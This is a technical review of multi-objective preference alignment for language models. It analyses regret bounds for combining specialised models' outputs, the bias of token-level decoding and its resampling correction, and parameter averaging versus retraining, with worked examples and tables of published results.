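In both cases, with no penalty, the model for the first objective always gives response 1 and the model for the second always gives response 2. But for a user who weights the objectives equally, the best response is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. A method that uses only the models must do the same thing in both cases, and it can't give responses 3 and 4 each more than half the probability. In at least one case, its average weighted reward is therefore at most ¼ when ½ was possible. Multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 makes the shortfall at least 250.

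A real penalty doesn't help unless it is a barrier. Suppose we double the rewards in the table and use a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference. The penalty's slope differs by at most 0.8 between a response that a policy never gives and one that it always gives. On the first objective, response 1's reward is 1 higher than the next best, which is more than 0.8, so the first model still always gives it. The same holds for response 2 and the second model. The best policy for equal weights always gives the hidden compromise and scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If a method can't determine whether the compromise is response 3 or 4, the best it can do in the worse case is to split its probability evenly between them, which scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

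The general proof uses the same argument with N ≥ 4 responses. Without a barrier, the slope stays between finite limits, so a large enough reward makes each specialised model always give one favourite response. Its probabilities then contain no information about the other responses. Of the remaining N − 2 responses, we choose the one to which the method gives the least probability, which is at most 1/(N − 2), and make it the good compromise. By raising the compromise's reward, we can make the shortfall exceed any number G.

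The last step of the printed proof has a gap. It extends the shortfall from the reward to the regularised objective by treating the method's output as a single response, so that the method and the best policy incur the same penalty. But a method can incur a smaller penalty by spreading its probability over several responses. In the chi-squared example, splitting the probability between two responses reduces the penalty from 0.3 to 0.1, so the shortfall of 0.5 in reward becomes 0.3 in the regularised objective.

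Making the reward gap larger fixes the proof. With a uniform reference, every policy's divergence lies between the smallest and largest values of f on the range from 0 to N. Let r be the difference between those two values. The proof takes β = 1, so the penalties for any two policies differ by at most r. Shi and colleagues set s, an adjustable amount in the construction, to G(N − 2)/(N − 3). Setting it to (G + r)(N − 2)/(N − 3) instead makes the shortfall in reward at least G + r, so a shortfall of at least G remains after the penalties. The specialised models stay the same, because the rewards of the responses they favour rise twice as much as the reward of the compromise.

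The theorem shows only that some cases fail, so Shi and colleagues go too far in concluding that developers shouldn't use divergences such as chi-squared. The chi-squared formula recovers every reward correctly if every specialised model's optimum gives every response a nonzero probability. In that case, the combination rule reduces to the weighted arithmetic mean, because the slope of the chi-squared function is a straight line.

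In the headache example with a chi-squared penalty and β = 2, the best policy for helpfulness gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.29, 0.36 and 0.35, and the best policy for harmlessness gives them 0.10, 0.29 and 0.61. Averaging the two policies gives 0.19, 0.33 and 0.48, which is exactly the best policy for equal weights. Sending each conversation to one of the two models at random is therefore optimal here, though it did badly under KL. A developer may not know whether the condition holds, because a network with a softmax output never gives a probability of exactly zero. Where the optimum is zero, the network gives a tiny probability that the reward doesn't determine.

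### When the specialised models are imperfect

Shi and colleagues also bound the loss under reverse KL when the specialised models fall short of their optima. Their bound uses two quantities:

- L is the largest error in any specialised model's log-probability for a whole response, compared with the exact optimum for its reward. The maximum runs over all prompts and all responses.
- C is an upper limit on how far the reference lies from the specialised models and from their ideal versions, measured by KL(π_ref‖π).

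If the combined policy is the normalised geometric mean of the trained models, then

loss ≤ 2 × exp(C) × L

The proof measures the loss as a KL divergence from the optimum, which is the regret divided by β. We multiply the bound by β to get a bound on the regret in units of reward.

When π is the optimum, β KL(π_ref‖π) is the regret of the reference policy. C must therefore be at least as large as the improvement that ideal training would bring on any single objective, divided by β. Shi and colleagues expect C to be small because the penalty and early stopping keep models near the reference, but the bound becomes useless when preference training could bring a large improvement. In the headache example, the best policy for helpfulness with β = 0.1 scores 2.84 and the reference scores 1.2, so C is at least 16.4 and exp(C) is at least 13 million.

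The factor exp(C) comes from the method of proof, which replaces geometric means with arithmetic means, and it is unnecessary. Write π⋆_i for the exact optimum for objective i, π_w for the combination of the trained models and π⋆_w for the combination of the exact ones. Let c and c⋆ be the sums of the geometric means before normalisation, for the trained and the exact models. Then for every response,

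log[π_w(y)/π⋆_w(y)] = w_1 log[π_1(y)/π⋆_1(y)] + … + w_M log[π_M(y)/π⋆_M(y)] + log(c⋆/c)

Each log-ratio on the right lies between −L and L, so their weighted average does too. It follows that every term in the sum c is between e^(−L) and e^L times the matching term in c⋆. The last logarithm therefore also lies between −L and L. Adding the two parts, the log-ratio on the left is at most 2L for every response. The loss is the average of this log-ratio under π_w, so

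loss ≤ 2L

This needs no condition on the distance from the reference.

When L is below 4, the loss has a tighter bound than 2L. Kurennoy and colleagues use the fact that the KL divergence between two nearby distributions is about half the variance of their log-ratio. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, turns this into a bound that holds for errors of any size. The weighted error lies in an interval of width 2L, so the loss is at most (2L)²/8, or L²/2.

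We can compare these estimates in the mortgage example with β = 1. Suppose training for thoroughness ends at probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 instead of the optimal 0.615, 0.077 and 0.308, and the brevity model is exact. Then L is 0.26 and C is 0.31. With equal weights, the combined policy assigns probabilities of 0.247, 0.312 and 0.441, while the exact combined policy assigns 0.293, 0.293 and 0.414.

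| Estimate of the loss | Value |
|---|---|
| 2 exp(C) L | 0.72 |
| 2L | 0.52 |
| L²/2 | 0.034 |
| Half the variance of the weighted error | 0.0057 |
| Exact loss | 0.0053 |

Shi and colleagues also show that calibration error can exceed the optimal policy's by at most 4√(exp(C) L). This bound is informative only if it is below 1, which requires exp(C) L to be below 1/16. Putting L²/2 into the same argument gives a bound of 2L, which is informative for any L below 0.5.

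### How large is L for a language model?

Even without the exponential factor, L can be large, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. An error of 0.01 in each token's log-probability puts each probability within about 1% of its ideal value. If the errors all have the same sign, they add up to L = 2 over 200 tokens. The bound 2L is then 4, and L²/2 is 2. With β = 0.1, these limit the regret to 0.4 and 0.2. Over 2,000 tokens, L is 20, and the better of the two bounds allows a regret of 4.

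Typical losses could be much smaller. If the errors were independent from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total error over 200 tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.14, and half its variance would be 0.01. But some errors, such as those from stopping training early, tend to have the same sign throughout a response.

Negative weights magnify the errors. Shi and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 5 and harmlessness a weight of −4, so the absolute values of the weights added up to 9. The weighted error can therefore be as large as 9L, which raises the bound from 2L to 18L.

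The argument for the 2L bound also works for other divergences if we state it in terms of rewards. With Z included, the combined policy is exactly optimal for the weighted sum of the rewards implied by the trained models. Suppose each implied reward is within ε of the true one for every response, after we add a suitable constant for each prompt. Switching from the implied rewards to the true ones then changes any policy's score by at most ε. The combined policy's score can fall by at most ε and the true optimum's can rise by at most ε, so the regret is at most 2ε. For reverse KL, ε is at most βL, which gives the same bound as before.

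The choice of divergence affects how much an error in probability changes the implied reward. Suppose a model should give a response 0.01 times its reference probability but gives it 0.011 times. Under reverse KL, this 10% error changes the implied reward by about 0.1β. Under forward KL, whose slope is −1/u, the same error changes the reward by about 9β. Combining models trained with forward KL therefore requires far more accurate probabilities for responses that a model has learned to avoid.

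No bound that replaces L with each specialised model's own regret can hold in general, although one would be convenient because developers care about that regret anyway. The four responses show why, again with the doubled rewards, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, but now with a reverse KL penalty. Each ideal specialised model gives response 3, the compromise, about once in 22,000 responses and the useless response 4 about once in 490 million. These tiny probabilities contain all the information that the combination needs, and the ideal combined policy gives response 3 in 99.99% of cases.

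Suppose instead that, after training, both models give responses 3 and 4 a probability of one in a million each. Each model's regret on its own objective is less than 0.00001, so ordinary testing would not reveal a problem. Yet the combined policy gives responses 3 and 4 about half the time each. Its average weighted reward is about 0.5 instead of 1, and its regret is 0.43. A developer could look for such errors by comparing the implied rewards of responses that every specialised model rarely gives but that might suit a user with mixed priorities.

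## Does choosing one token at a time give the same result?

Choosing one token at a time does not, in general, give the same result. The optimality result for exact specialised models applies to the probabilities of whole responses, while a practical decoder combines and rescales the models' probabilities at every token. Even under reverse KL, where both procedures take geometric means, rescaling at every token instead of once over whole responses can change the outcome a lot.

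### A two-token example

Suppose two specialised models both begin a response with token a or token b, each with probability 0.5. After a, both always continue with c. After b, the first model gives d a probability of 0.99 and e a probability of 0.01, and the second model does the reverse. The user weights the two objectives equally.

| Response | First model | Second model | Geometric mean | Whole-response rule | Token-level rule |
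|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.5 |
| bd | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| be | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.25 |

The whole-response rule divides the three geometric means by their sum, 0.5995. The token-level rule starts with the first token, where the models agree, and keeps the even odds. If it picks b, the geometric means for d and e are both about 0.0995, and rescaling raises each to one half. This discards their sum, which was only 0.199. Each response that begins with b has a very low probability under one of the models, but the decoder has already chosen b when it reaches this disagreement.

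Choosing one token at a time can lose all the available improvement over the reference policy. If the reference gives ac, bd and be probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the token-level policy is identical to it, and its regret with β = 1 is the full 0.296.

To get the first token right, a decoder would have to weigh each candidate token v by what can follow it:

exact probability of v ∝ π_1(v)^w_1 × … × π_M(v)^w_M × F(v)

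Here F(v) sums the same weighted product of the models' probabilities over every possible continuation after v. In the example, F is 1 after a and 0.199 after b, which gives a its probability of 0.834. For a real language model, the sum has far too many terms to compute.

### A correction factor that comes free

Kurennoy and colleagues take the whole-response geometric mean as their target and ask how to sample from it. Their starting point is that the token-level decoder already computes what it needs to measure its own bias. At step t, let z_t be the sum of the geometric means before rescaling, and let ρ(y) be the product of these sums along the response y. Then

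exact probability of y = token-level probability of y × ρ(y) / c

where c is the sum of the geometric means over all whole responses. In the example ρ is 1 for ac and 0.199 for the other two responses, and 0.5 × 1/0.5995 is again 0.834.

With non-negative weights, z_t is at most one, and equals one only where all the models with a positive weight agree. Its negative logarithm is the weighted sum of the KL divergences from the combined next-token distribution to each model's own. So −log ρ adds up the disagreement along a response, and the token-level decoder gives too much probability to responses on which the models disagree a lot. This error comes only from differences in ρ between responses, so if every response had the same ρ, the decoder would be exact however much the models disagreed.

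Applying a softmax to the weighted logits gives the right token probabilities, but its normaliser isn't z_t, because z_t also depends on each model's own normaliser. Developers often cut off unlikely tokens, but this breaks the correction if they do it only to the combined distribution, because some responses in the target can then never be drawn.

### Resampling and Metropolis–Hastings

Kurennoy and colleagues compare two older sampling methods that can use ρ. Both draw M responses from the token-level decoder and return one of them, without needing a reward model or the unknown c.

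*Importance resampling* picks one of the M candidates with probability proportional to ρ. *Metropolis–Hastings* goes through them in order. It holds the first candidate, and at each later one it switches with probability ρ(new)/ρ(current), or with certainty if that ratio is above one. In the two-token example, they return ac with these probabilities:

| Candidates | Importance resampling | Metropolis–Hastings |
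|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.734 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Target | 0.834 | 0.834 |

Simply returning the candidate with the highest ρ would overshoot, giving ac 97% of the time with five candidates.

In their main theorem, Kurennoy and colleagues prove that Metropolis–Hastings is never further from the target than importance resampling with the same number of candidates, under any f-divergence. With two or more candidates, it is strictly closer in KL and in total variation unless the decoder was already exact.

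The proof reproduces both methods' response probabilities with one procedure, which gives each candidate a random number, divides it by the candidate's ρ, and returns the candidate with the smallest result. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 give the same probabilities as Metropolis–Hastings, and exponential numbers give those of importance resampling. We can make the exponential numbers from the uniform ones by replacing each U with −log(1 − U), which stretches large numbers proportionally more than small ones. A candidate with a higher ρ can be chosen with a larger number, so whenever this replacement changes which candidate is chosen, the new one has a lower ρ. Both methods return high-ρ responses too rarely, so Metropolis–Hastings, which returns them more often, is closer to the target.

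Other selection rules can do better than Metropolis–Hastings on some problems. Suppose two equally likely candidates have ρ of ½ and 1, so the second's target probability is 0.667. With two draws, Metropolis–Hastings gives it a probability of 0.625, while resampling in proportion to ρ² gives it 0.65. Kurennoy and colleagues prove, for total variation, KL and chi-squared, that any rule that uses only the values of ρ and beats Metropolis–Hastings on one problem must do worse on another.

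If the specialised models are exact, the correction reduces the regret of the token-level decoder by at least β times the expected value of

log(average of ρ over the candidates) − average of log ρ over the candidates

With two candidates in the example and β = 1, the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.148, and the true improvement under Metropolis–Hastings is 0.241. The bound is useful because researchers can estimate it for a real language model, even though they can't compute the model's output distribution after the correction.

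### How large is the bias in practice?

Kurennoy and colleagues first combined three artificial models with a vocabulary of four tokens, which let them calculate every probability exactly. These are the average KL divergences from the target, with Metropolis–Hastings as the correction:

| Length and type of model | No correction | 2 candidates | 9 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 0.042 | 0.0024 | below 0.0001 |
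| 6 tokens | 0.154 | 0.022 | below 0.0001 |
| 10 tokens | 0.270 | 0.060 | 0.0008 |
| 6 tokens, more confident models | 0.603 | 0.181 | 0.0089 |

The second candidate does most of the work. The bias grows with length and with how sharply the models commit themselves.

They then used DPO to train two adapters for Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small Google model, one for correct answers and one for short answers. They combined the adapters on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. With equal weights and 17 candidates, the correction reduced the output's KL divergence from the target by at least 1.64 on average, so the uncorrected decoder was at least that far from the target. If the two models were exact, this would correspond to at least 0.16 units of reward at β = 0.1, the value they used in training.

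| Method, equal weights | Candidates | Correct answers | Length of returned answer | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level decoder | 1 | 88.9% | 292 | 292 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 3 | 90.1% | 272 | 874 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 17 | 90.2% | 264 | 4,956 |
| Importance resampling | 17 | 90.2% | 264 | 4,956 |
| Majority vote | 17 | 91.3% | 287 | 4,956 |

The correction improved both objectives. The theorem distinguishes between the two sampling methods, but their results showed no visible difference here. A developer who mainly wants correct answers would do better to use the extra tokens for a vote.

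The results were weaker on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. With 17 candidates, the guaranteed improvement in KL was only between 0.06 and 0.28, depending on the weights. Metropolis–Hastings made responses more harmless but less helpful. The weighted score fell when the weight on helpfulness was 0.5 or 0.75. The guarantee covers only the regularised objective, so a user who judges the system by its raw scores may see no benefit.

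The correction can also make the output worse, because it moves the output towards the combination of the models as trained, and that combination may be wrong. Kurennoy and colleagues construct a case in which two ideal models would disagree strongly after one opening token and mildly after the other, but the trained models reverse this pattern. The token-level decoder doesn't use later disagreement when it chooses the opening token, so the error doesn't affect it. The correction does rely on that disagreement, so in this case every additional candidate increases the true regret.

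### What the correction costs

Drawing M candidates takes about M times the computation of drawing one, and choosing among them takes almost no time. Waiting time rises far less than computation because a graphics processor can generate the candidates in parallel. On a single H200, with equal weights, an answer took 21.1 seconds with one candidate, 25.3 with three and 28.0 with nine. However, Kurennoy and colleagues served one prompt at a time. A busy server has less idle capacity for the extra work, so its time per response would presumably grow by a factor closer to three or nine, as the number of tokens does.

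Using less computation for each candidate can make room for several. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, trained one network with a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. The heads share all the earlier layers, so the network runs once per token, and the decoder adds the heads' weighted logits before the softmax. Compared with a single head, two heads increased average response time by 13% and memory use by 7%. Kurennoy and colleagues point out that adding the logits this way is the same token-level rule, so it has the same kind of bias.

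In tests by Shen and colleagues, changing the rule's weights still had roughly the intended effect. On maths problems, moving weight from accuracy to engagement made the answers steadily more engaging with only a modest loss of accuracy. On a general set of instructions, equal weights scored higher on helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness than any single head. When they kept only training comparisons on which helpfulness and honesty disagreed, the equal mixture scored between the helpfulness and honesty heads on both measures. The tests don't measure how close the output comes to the whole-response target. The heads also aren't independently trained specialists, because they share layers that learn from all the objectives together.

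### Greedy search is a separate problem

So far the decoder has drawn its tokens at random. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues instead take the token with the highest combined score at every step. This greedy search can miss the most probable response even with a single model. Suppose a model starts with token a 40% of the time and token b 60%. After a there is only one continuation, and after b there are two equally likely ones. The most probable response starts with a and has a probability of 0.4, but greedy search chooses b and ends with a response of probability 0.3.

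Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that greedy search can miss a model's best response when that response has a probability of at most a half. They then say this threshold identifies precisely when greedy search fails, which is too strong. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.6 at each of two steps, whatever came before, its best response has a probability of only 0.36, but greedy search still finds it.

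If a response has a probability above a half, each of its tokens must also have a probability above a half given the tokens before it, so greedy search will find it. This guarantee rarely applies to long text. Even if the best response has 200 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.99, its total probability is only 0.13.

Combined models lack even this guarantee. If we change the first example so that both models begin with b 55% of the time, the exact combined policy gives ac a probability of 0.80, but greedy search picks b and returns a response with a probability of 0.10. The argument for a single model fails because the scores greedy search compares at the first step aren't the combined policy's own next-token probabilities.

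Beam search would help here. If it keeps both a and b, it then compares ac with bd using the models' probabilities for the whole text, and ac wins easily. This requires adding up the models' own log-probabilities. If the program instead rescales the combined probabilities at each step and adds up their logarithms, it loses the factor ρ again. Beam search can also drop the right opening before the evidence for it appears, which is more likely when there are thousands of possible openings and the beam keeps only a few.

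Shi and colleagues introduce greedy search as a way to turn response-level decoding into token-level decoding "without much performance loss". But in their limitations, they acknowledge that decoding a response-level distribution at the token level may degrade performance, and suggest that energy-based methods, which search over whole responses, could help. They don't distinguish the bias caused by rescaling at each step from the errors of greedy search, though the two need different remedies. Drawing more candidates and weighting them by ρ addresses the bias, while a wider beam addresses the search errors.

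### When is the bias likely to be small?

The size of the bias depends on how much ρ varies between responses. When this variation is small, the KL divergence from the target is about half the variance of log ρ.

One favourable case is when the models have stayed close together. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that as the models approach a common policy, the divergence shrinks with the fourth power of their separation, so halving the separation cuts the divergence to about 1/16. With two candidates, halving the separation cuts it to about 1/256 under Metropolis–Hastings, but only to about 1/16 under importance resampling. A strong KL penalty keeps the models close enough for these results to apply, but developers who use a very small β can't count on that.

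The token-level rule is also more accurate when the weights are uneven, and it is exact when one model has all the weight. In the two-token example, moving from equal weights to 0.9 and 0.1 reduces the divergence from 0.296 to 0.025. The bias therefore most affects users who want an even compromise, who also have the most reason to combine models.

The shortcut is less accurate for longer responses. On 50 GSM8K questions, Kurennoy and colleagues calculated the exact divergence over continuations of up to four tokens, starting halfway through an answer. With equal weights, it averaged 0.0013. Whole answers are about 70 times as long, but their divergence was at least 1,000 times as large. The short test also limited each model to eight possible tokens at each step, which may account for some of the gap. Another likely reason is that if an early choice commits the response to a full worked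 solution, the brevity model will disfavor it repeatedly, and the differences in log ρ add up.

Drawing more candidates can't compensate for this indefinitely, because a selection rule can only choose among responses the decoder produced. For a response made of many independent forks like the one in the two-token example, the number of candidates needed grows roughly like e^(0.244 × number of forks), which is 11 for ten forks and about 200,000 for fifty. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that for long responses, with about that many candidates, even a rule with access to every probability would be about 0.5 from the target in total variation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet a decoder that looked one token ahead would handle each of these forks exactly, with computation proportional to the length. Estimating F while generating is therefore more promising for long text than choosing among finished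 responses.

A developer can do a first check by recording ρ for a sample of ordinary responses. If the values vary widely, the token-level decoder is biased for that prompt and weighting. Nearly equal values suggest little bias but don't rule it out, because the target may put much of its probability on responses that the decoder almost never gives.

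## How do combining outputs, averaging parameters and retraining compare?

MOD runs every specialised model for every token. A developer can avoid this by averaging the models' parameters once and serving the resulting model, or by training a new model for each weighting. Averaging takes the least compute of the three methods but has the weakest theoretical support. In experiments, the ranking of the three methods changes from one test to the next.

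### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start with one fine-tuned model and train a separate copy for each reward. If θ_i stands for all the parameters of copy i, the combined model has the parameters

λ_1 θ_1 + … + λ_M θ_M

where the λs are non-negative and sum to one. The developer can set them equal to the user's weighting w, or try several values on test prompts and keep the best.

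A network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks could easily produce a useless one. In practice, copies fine-tuned from the same starting model often average well, a property called *linear mode connectivity*. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses: that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the same weighted average of the copies' scores, and that the averaged models together cover the whole Pareto front. If the second holds, then for every weighting w, some choice of λs gives a model that is optimal for the weighted reward.

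They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified case, where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and the curvatures share the same axes. A network with two parameters shows why the result is only approximate. Suppose one reward peaks at (0, 0) and the other at (1, 1), and the second reward is three times as steep in the second parameter as in the first. The best point for equal weights is (0.5, 0.75), which isn't on the line between the peaks. The best point on that line, (0.67, 0.67), scores slightly lower.

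Under reverse KL, MOD averages the models' logits at each token. Averaging the parameters gives nearly the same logits if fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little, because the logits are then almost linear in those changes. The difference shrinks roughly with the square of the parameter changes, and Shi and colleagues point out that there is none if only a final linear layer was trained. All this depends on a shared starting model, and Rame and colleagues note that linear mode connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch.

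They tested parameter averaging on LLaMA-7B with PPO and low-rank adapters, and compared it with retraining on several mixtures of two rewards. They measured the area between the achieved front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and retraining 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and retraining 1.186. Averaging therefore came close to retraining but needed only two training runs.

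### The counterexample

Shi and colleagues disprove the general form of the second hypothesis with a tiny network. The example has three responses, and reward i is 1 for response i and 0 for the others. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1.

The network has two layers. The first turns a constant input into three numbers and replaces any negative number with zero. The second turns these into three logits. In specialised model 1, the first layer outputs (1, 0, 0), and the second layer's only nonzero entry is a 1, which passes the first number to the first logit. The logits are therefore (1, 0, 0), which is optimal for the first reward. The other two models do the same in the second and third positions.

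Averaging the parameters makes the first layer output (λ_1, λ_2, λ_3). The second layer then multiplies each number by the same λ again, so the logits are

(λ_1², λ_2², λ_3²)

For a user with weighting (0, 1/3, 2/3), the optimal logits are (t, t + 1/3, t + 2/3) for any constant t, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax. The λs would have to be the square roots of these logits, so t can't be negative. At t = 0 the square roots sum to 0 + 0.577 + 0.816 = 1.39, and a larger t increases the sum. The λs have to sum to 1, so no choice of λs works. Averaging the three models' logits gives (0, 1/3, 2/3), which is optimal.

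The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that the loss is large, and in this example it is small. With the user's weighting as the λs, the three responses have probabilities of 0.272, 0.304 and 0.424, while the optimal probabilities are 0.230, 0.321 and 0.448. The regret is about 0.005, compared with 0.037 for the untrained reference, so averaging achieves 87% of the possible improvement. Searching for better λs reduces the regret only to about 0.004.

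The failure also depends on which parameters training finds. Suppose the first layer outputs (1, 0, 0) in all three models, and each second layer has that model's logits in the column that multiplies the first number. The three policies are the same as before, but averaging the parameters now averages the logits and gives the exact optimum.

Low-rank adapters can cause the same problem, because each adapter stores its change to a layer as a product of two small matrices. A developer who averages those matrices separately and then multiplies the averages gets squared λs and cross terms that appear in neither adapter. Averaging the products instead avoids this.

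For most other divergences, Shi and colleagues need only one layer, whose parameters are the logarithms of the response probabilities. Averaging these parameters gives the geometric mean of the policies, which is the right combination only for reverse KL, so the loss from averaging can be much larger under other divergences. In the mortgage example under forward KL with β = 1, the exact policy for equal weights gives the compromise a probability of 0.644, but averaging gives it 0.414. The regret is 0.126, compared with 0.222 for the reference, so averaging achieves only 43% of the possible improvement. For divergences without a barrier, the failure follows from Shi and colleagues' theorem that no method can have a general guarantee.

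The theorem contradicts the claim that averaging parameters always reaches the optimum. Rame and colleagues more cautiously called Pareto optimality a working hypothesis. They defined it relative to what a shared training procedure can reach, because nobody knows the true Pareto front of a real language model.

### Reversing the signs in attention

A second argument against averaging parameters uses a language model's attention layers. An attention layer calculates how much one token influences another by multiplying a *query* by a *key*, which it computes with two matrices, Q and K. Reversing the sign of every entry in both matrices doesn't change the product, just as 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3) are both 6. Two models that differ only in these signs therefore behave identically, but averaging them equally makes both matrices zero, so the attention scores in that layer are all 0.

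Shi and colleagues tried this on T5-Large models tuned for relevance and factuality. With normal models, MOD and averaging performed comparably. When the researchers reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model, averaging fell noticeably behind. The reversal couldn't affect MOD because MOD uses only the models' outputs.

Fine-tuning from a shared starting model would hardly ever reverse a whole matrix, so developers shouldn't expect this failure. But it shows that two models can pass all the same tests and still average badly, so the models' behaviour alone can't guarantee that averaging will work.

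### The 2024 experiments

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, which is now old and small. They trained specialised versions with PPO and scored outputs with the same reward models they had used in training. On Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, MOD generally scored above both parameter averaging and MORLHF, which retrains with PPO on the weighted reward.

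They also trained models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on Anthropic's conversations. MOD clearly beat averaging for each pair of objectives, but MORLHF balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did. Shi and colleagues' headline improvement of 12.8% over averaging comes from combining all three objectives with equal weights, which gave a weighted reward of 0.44 for MOD and 0.39 for averaging.

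The next table shows all ten of their mixed weightings. To calculate the last column, we weight each specialised model's three published rewards, add them up, and take the highest of the three models' totals.

| Weights: helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Averaging | MOD | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.35 (humour) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.27 (harmlessness) |
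| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.05 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.81 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| Equal | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.66 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.46 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 (humour) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.37 (helpfulness) |

MOD beats averaging at seven of the ten weightings, and the three where it loses all put at least 0.4 on helpfulness. The 12.8% figure isn't very informative, because adding 1 to every reward would reduce it to 3.6% without changing anyone's preferences.

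More surprisingly, the last column shows that at every weighting, one of the specialised models has a higher weighted reward than either combination. A developer who cared only about this score could give each user the most suitable specialised model instead of combining models.

The data also conflict with the hypothesis that averaging parameters does at least as well as a weighted average of the copies' scores. If each user got one of the three copies at random, the average scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour would be 0.32, 0.31 and 0.60. The parameter-averaged model scored 0.49, 0.22 and 0.46, so it did worse on harmlessness and humour. Its average across the three objectives was 0.39, compared with 0.41 for choosing at random and 0.44 for MOD.

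### Why higher rewards don't settle it

These results needn't contradict the theory that the exact combination maximises the weighted reward minus the penalty. A specialised model can have a higher weighted reward if it has moved further from the reference. Suppose that only the helpfulness reward varies between responses to some prompt. With equal weights, that reward counts a third as much as it does for the helpfulness model, so the optimum stays closer to the reference and has both a lower reward and a smaller penalty.

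At equal weights, the humour model leads MOD by 0.22. If β were 0.1, a KL divergence 2.2 higher than MOD's would cancel this lead. A difference that large is easily possible, because a response's divergence adds up over all its tokens. But imperfect PPO training and the bias from choosing one token at a time could also explain why MOD scored lower. We can't tell these explanations apart, because Shi and colleagues didn't measure the divergence.

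The comparison between MOD and averaging has the same weakness. In the three-response counterexample, averaging produces a policy closer to the reference than the optimal policy is. If this also happens in large models, part of MOD's advantage in reward comes from moving further from the reference. Researchers could check this by sampling from both methods and plotting reward against divergence.

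MOD's win over MORLHF on Reddit summaries is also odd, because with perfect training no method could reach a higher regularised objective than MORLHF. Either the PPO runs ended before reaching their optimum, which is likely since each lasted only 100 batches, or MOD moved further from the reference.

### DPO models and larger models

For the safety experiments, Shi and colleagues trained one copy of Alpaca-7B on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of harmlessness, using f-DPO under four divergences. MOD generally beat averaging parameters under all four. Under reverse KL, they also compared MOD with MODPO, a version of DPO that trains a model for each weighting, and MODPO did slightly better.

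The experiment on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates several qualities of each response, used Mistral-7B models trained for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. Training was stopped early to see how imperfect models combine. The scores below are averages over those three qualities plus correctness and coherence, and the combinations use equal weights.

| Divergence used in training | Averaging | MOD | Best specialised model |
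|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 57.78 | 59.52 | 58.95 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 57.59 | 59.41 | 58.48 |
| α = 0.3 | 54.43 | 56.02 | 57.19 |
| α = 0.5 | 51.71 | 56.39 | 56.85 |

MOD beats averaging in every row and beats the best specialised model in two rows. Averaging does worst at α = 0.5, mainly because its verbosity score is 33.6, compared with 44.5 for MOD. These results agree better with the theory than the PPO results do. However, each score comes from only 200 prompts, and the α = 0.3 results don't show the same large gap.

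The largest test combined one 7-billion-parameter model with two 13-billion-parameter models, all from the TÜLU 2 family. The smaller model specialises in coding, and the other two in safety and general quality. Parameter averaging can't combine models of different sizes, so the test had no averaging baseline. Higher scores are better except for toxicity.

| Model, or weights on coding, safety and general | Reasoning | Maths | Toxicity | Coding |
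|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| MOD, equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| MOD, 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

With most of the weight on coding, the combination beats all three models on reasoning and coding. Shi and colleagues report improvements of 7.9% to 33.3% over the coding model alone on the three capability tests. The 33.3% is for maths, where the general model alone beats the combination. Equal weights gave a lower coding score than any single model, so a developer would have to test the weights before relying on them.

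### Independent tests in 2025

Averaging, MOD and retraining with PPO have since become standard baselines. For example, *LLMdoctor* (2026) presents a method for steering models during generation and compares it with versions of all three built on Alpaca-7B. Most of the newer comparisons come from researchers presenting their own method, which usually wins, so the relative order of the older methods is more informative.

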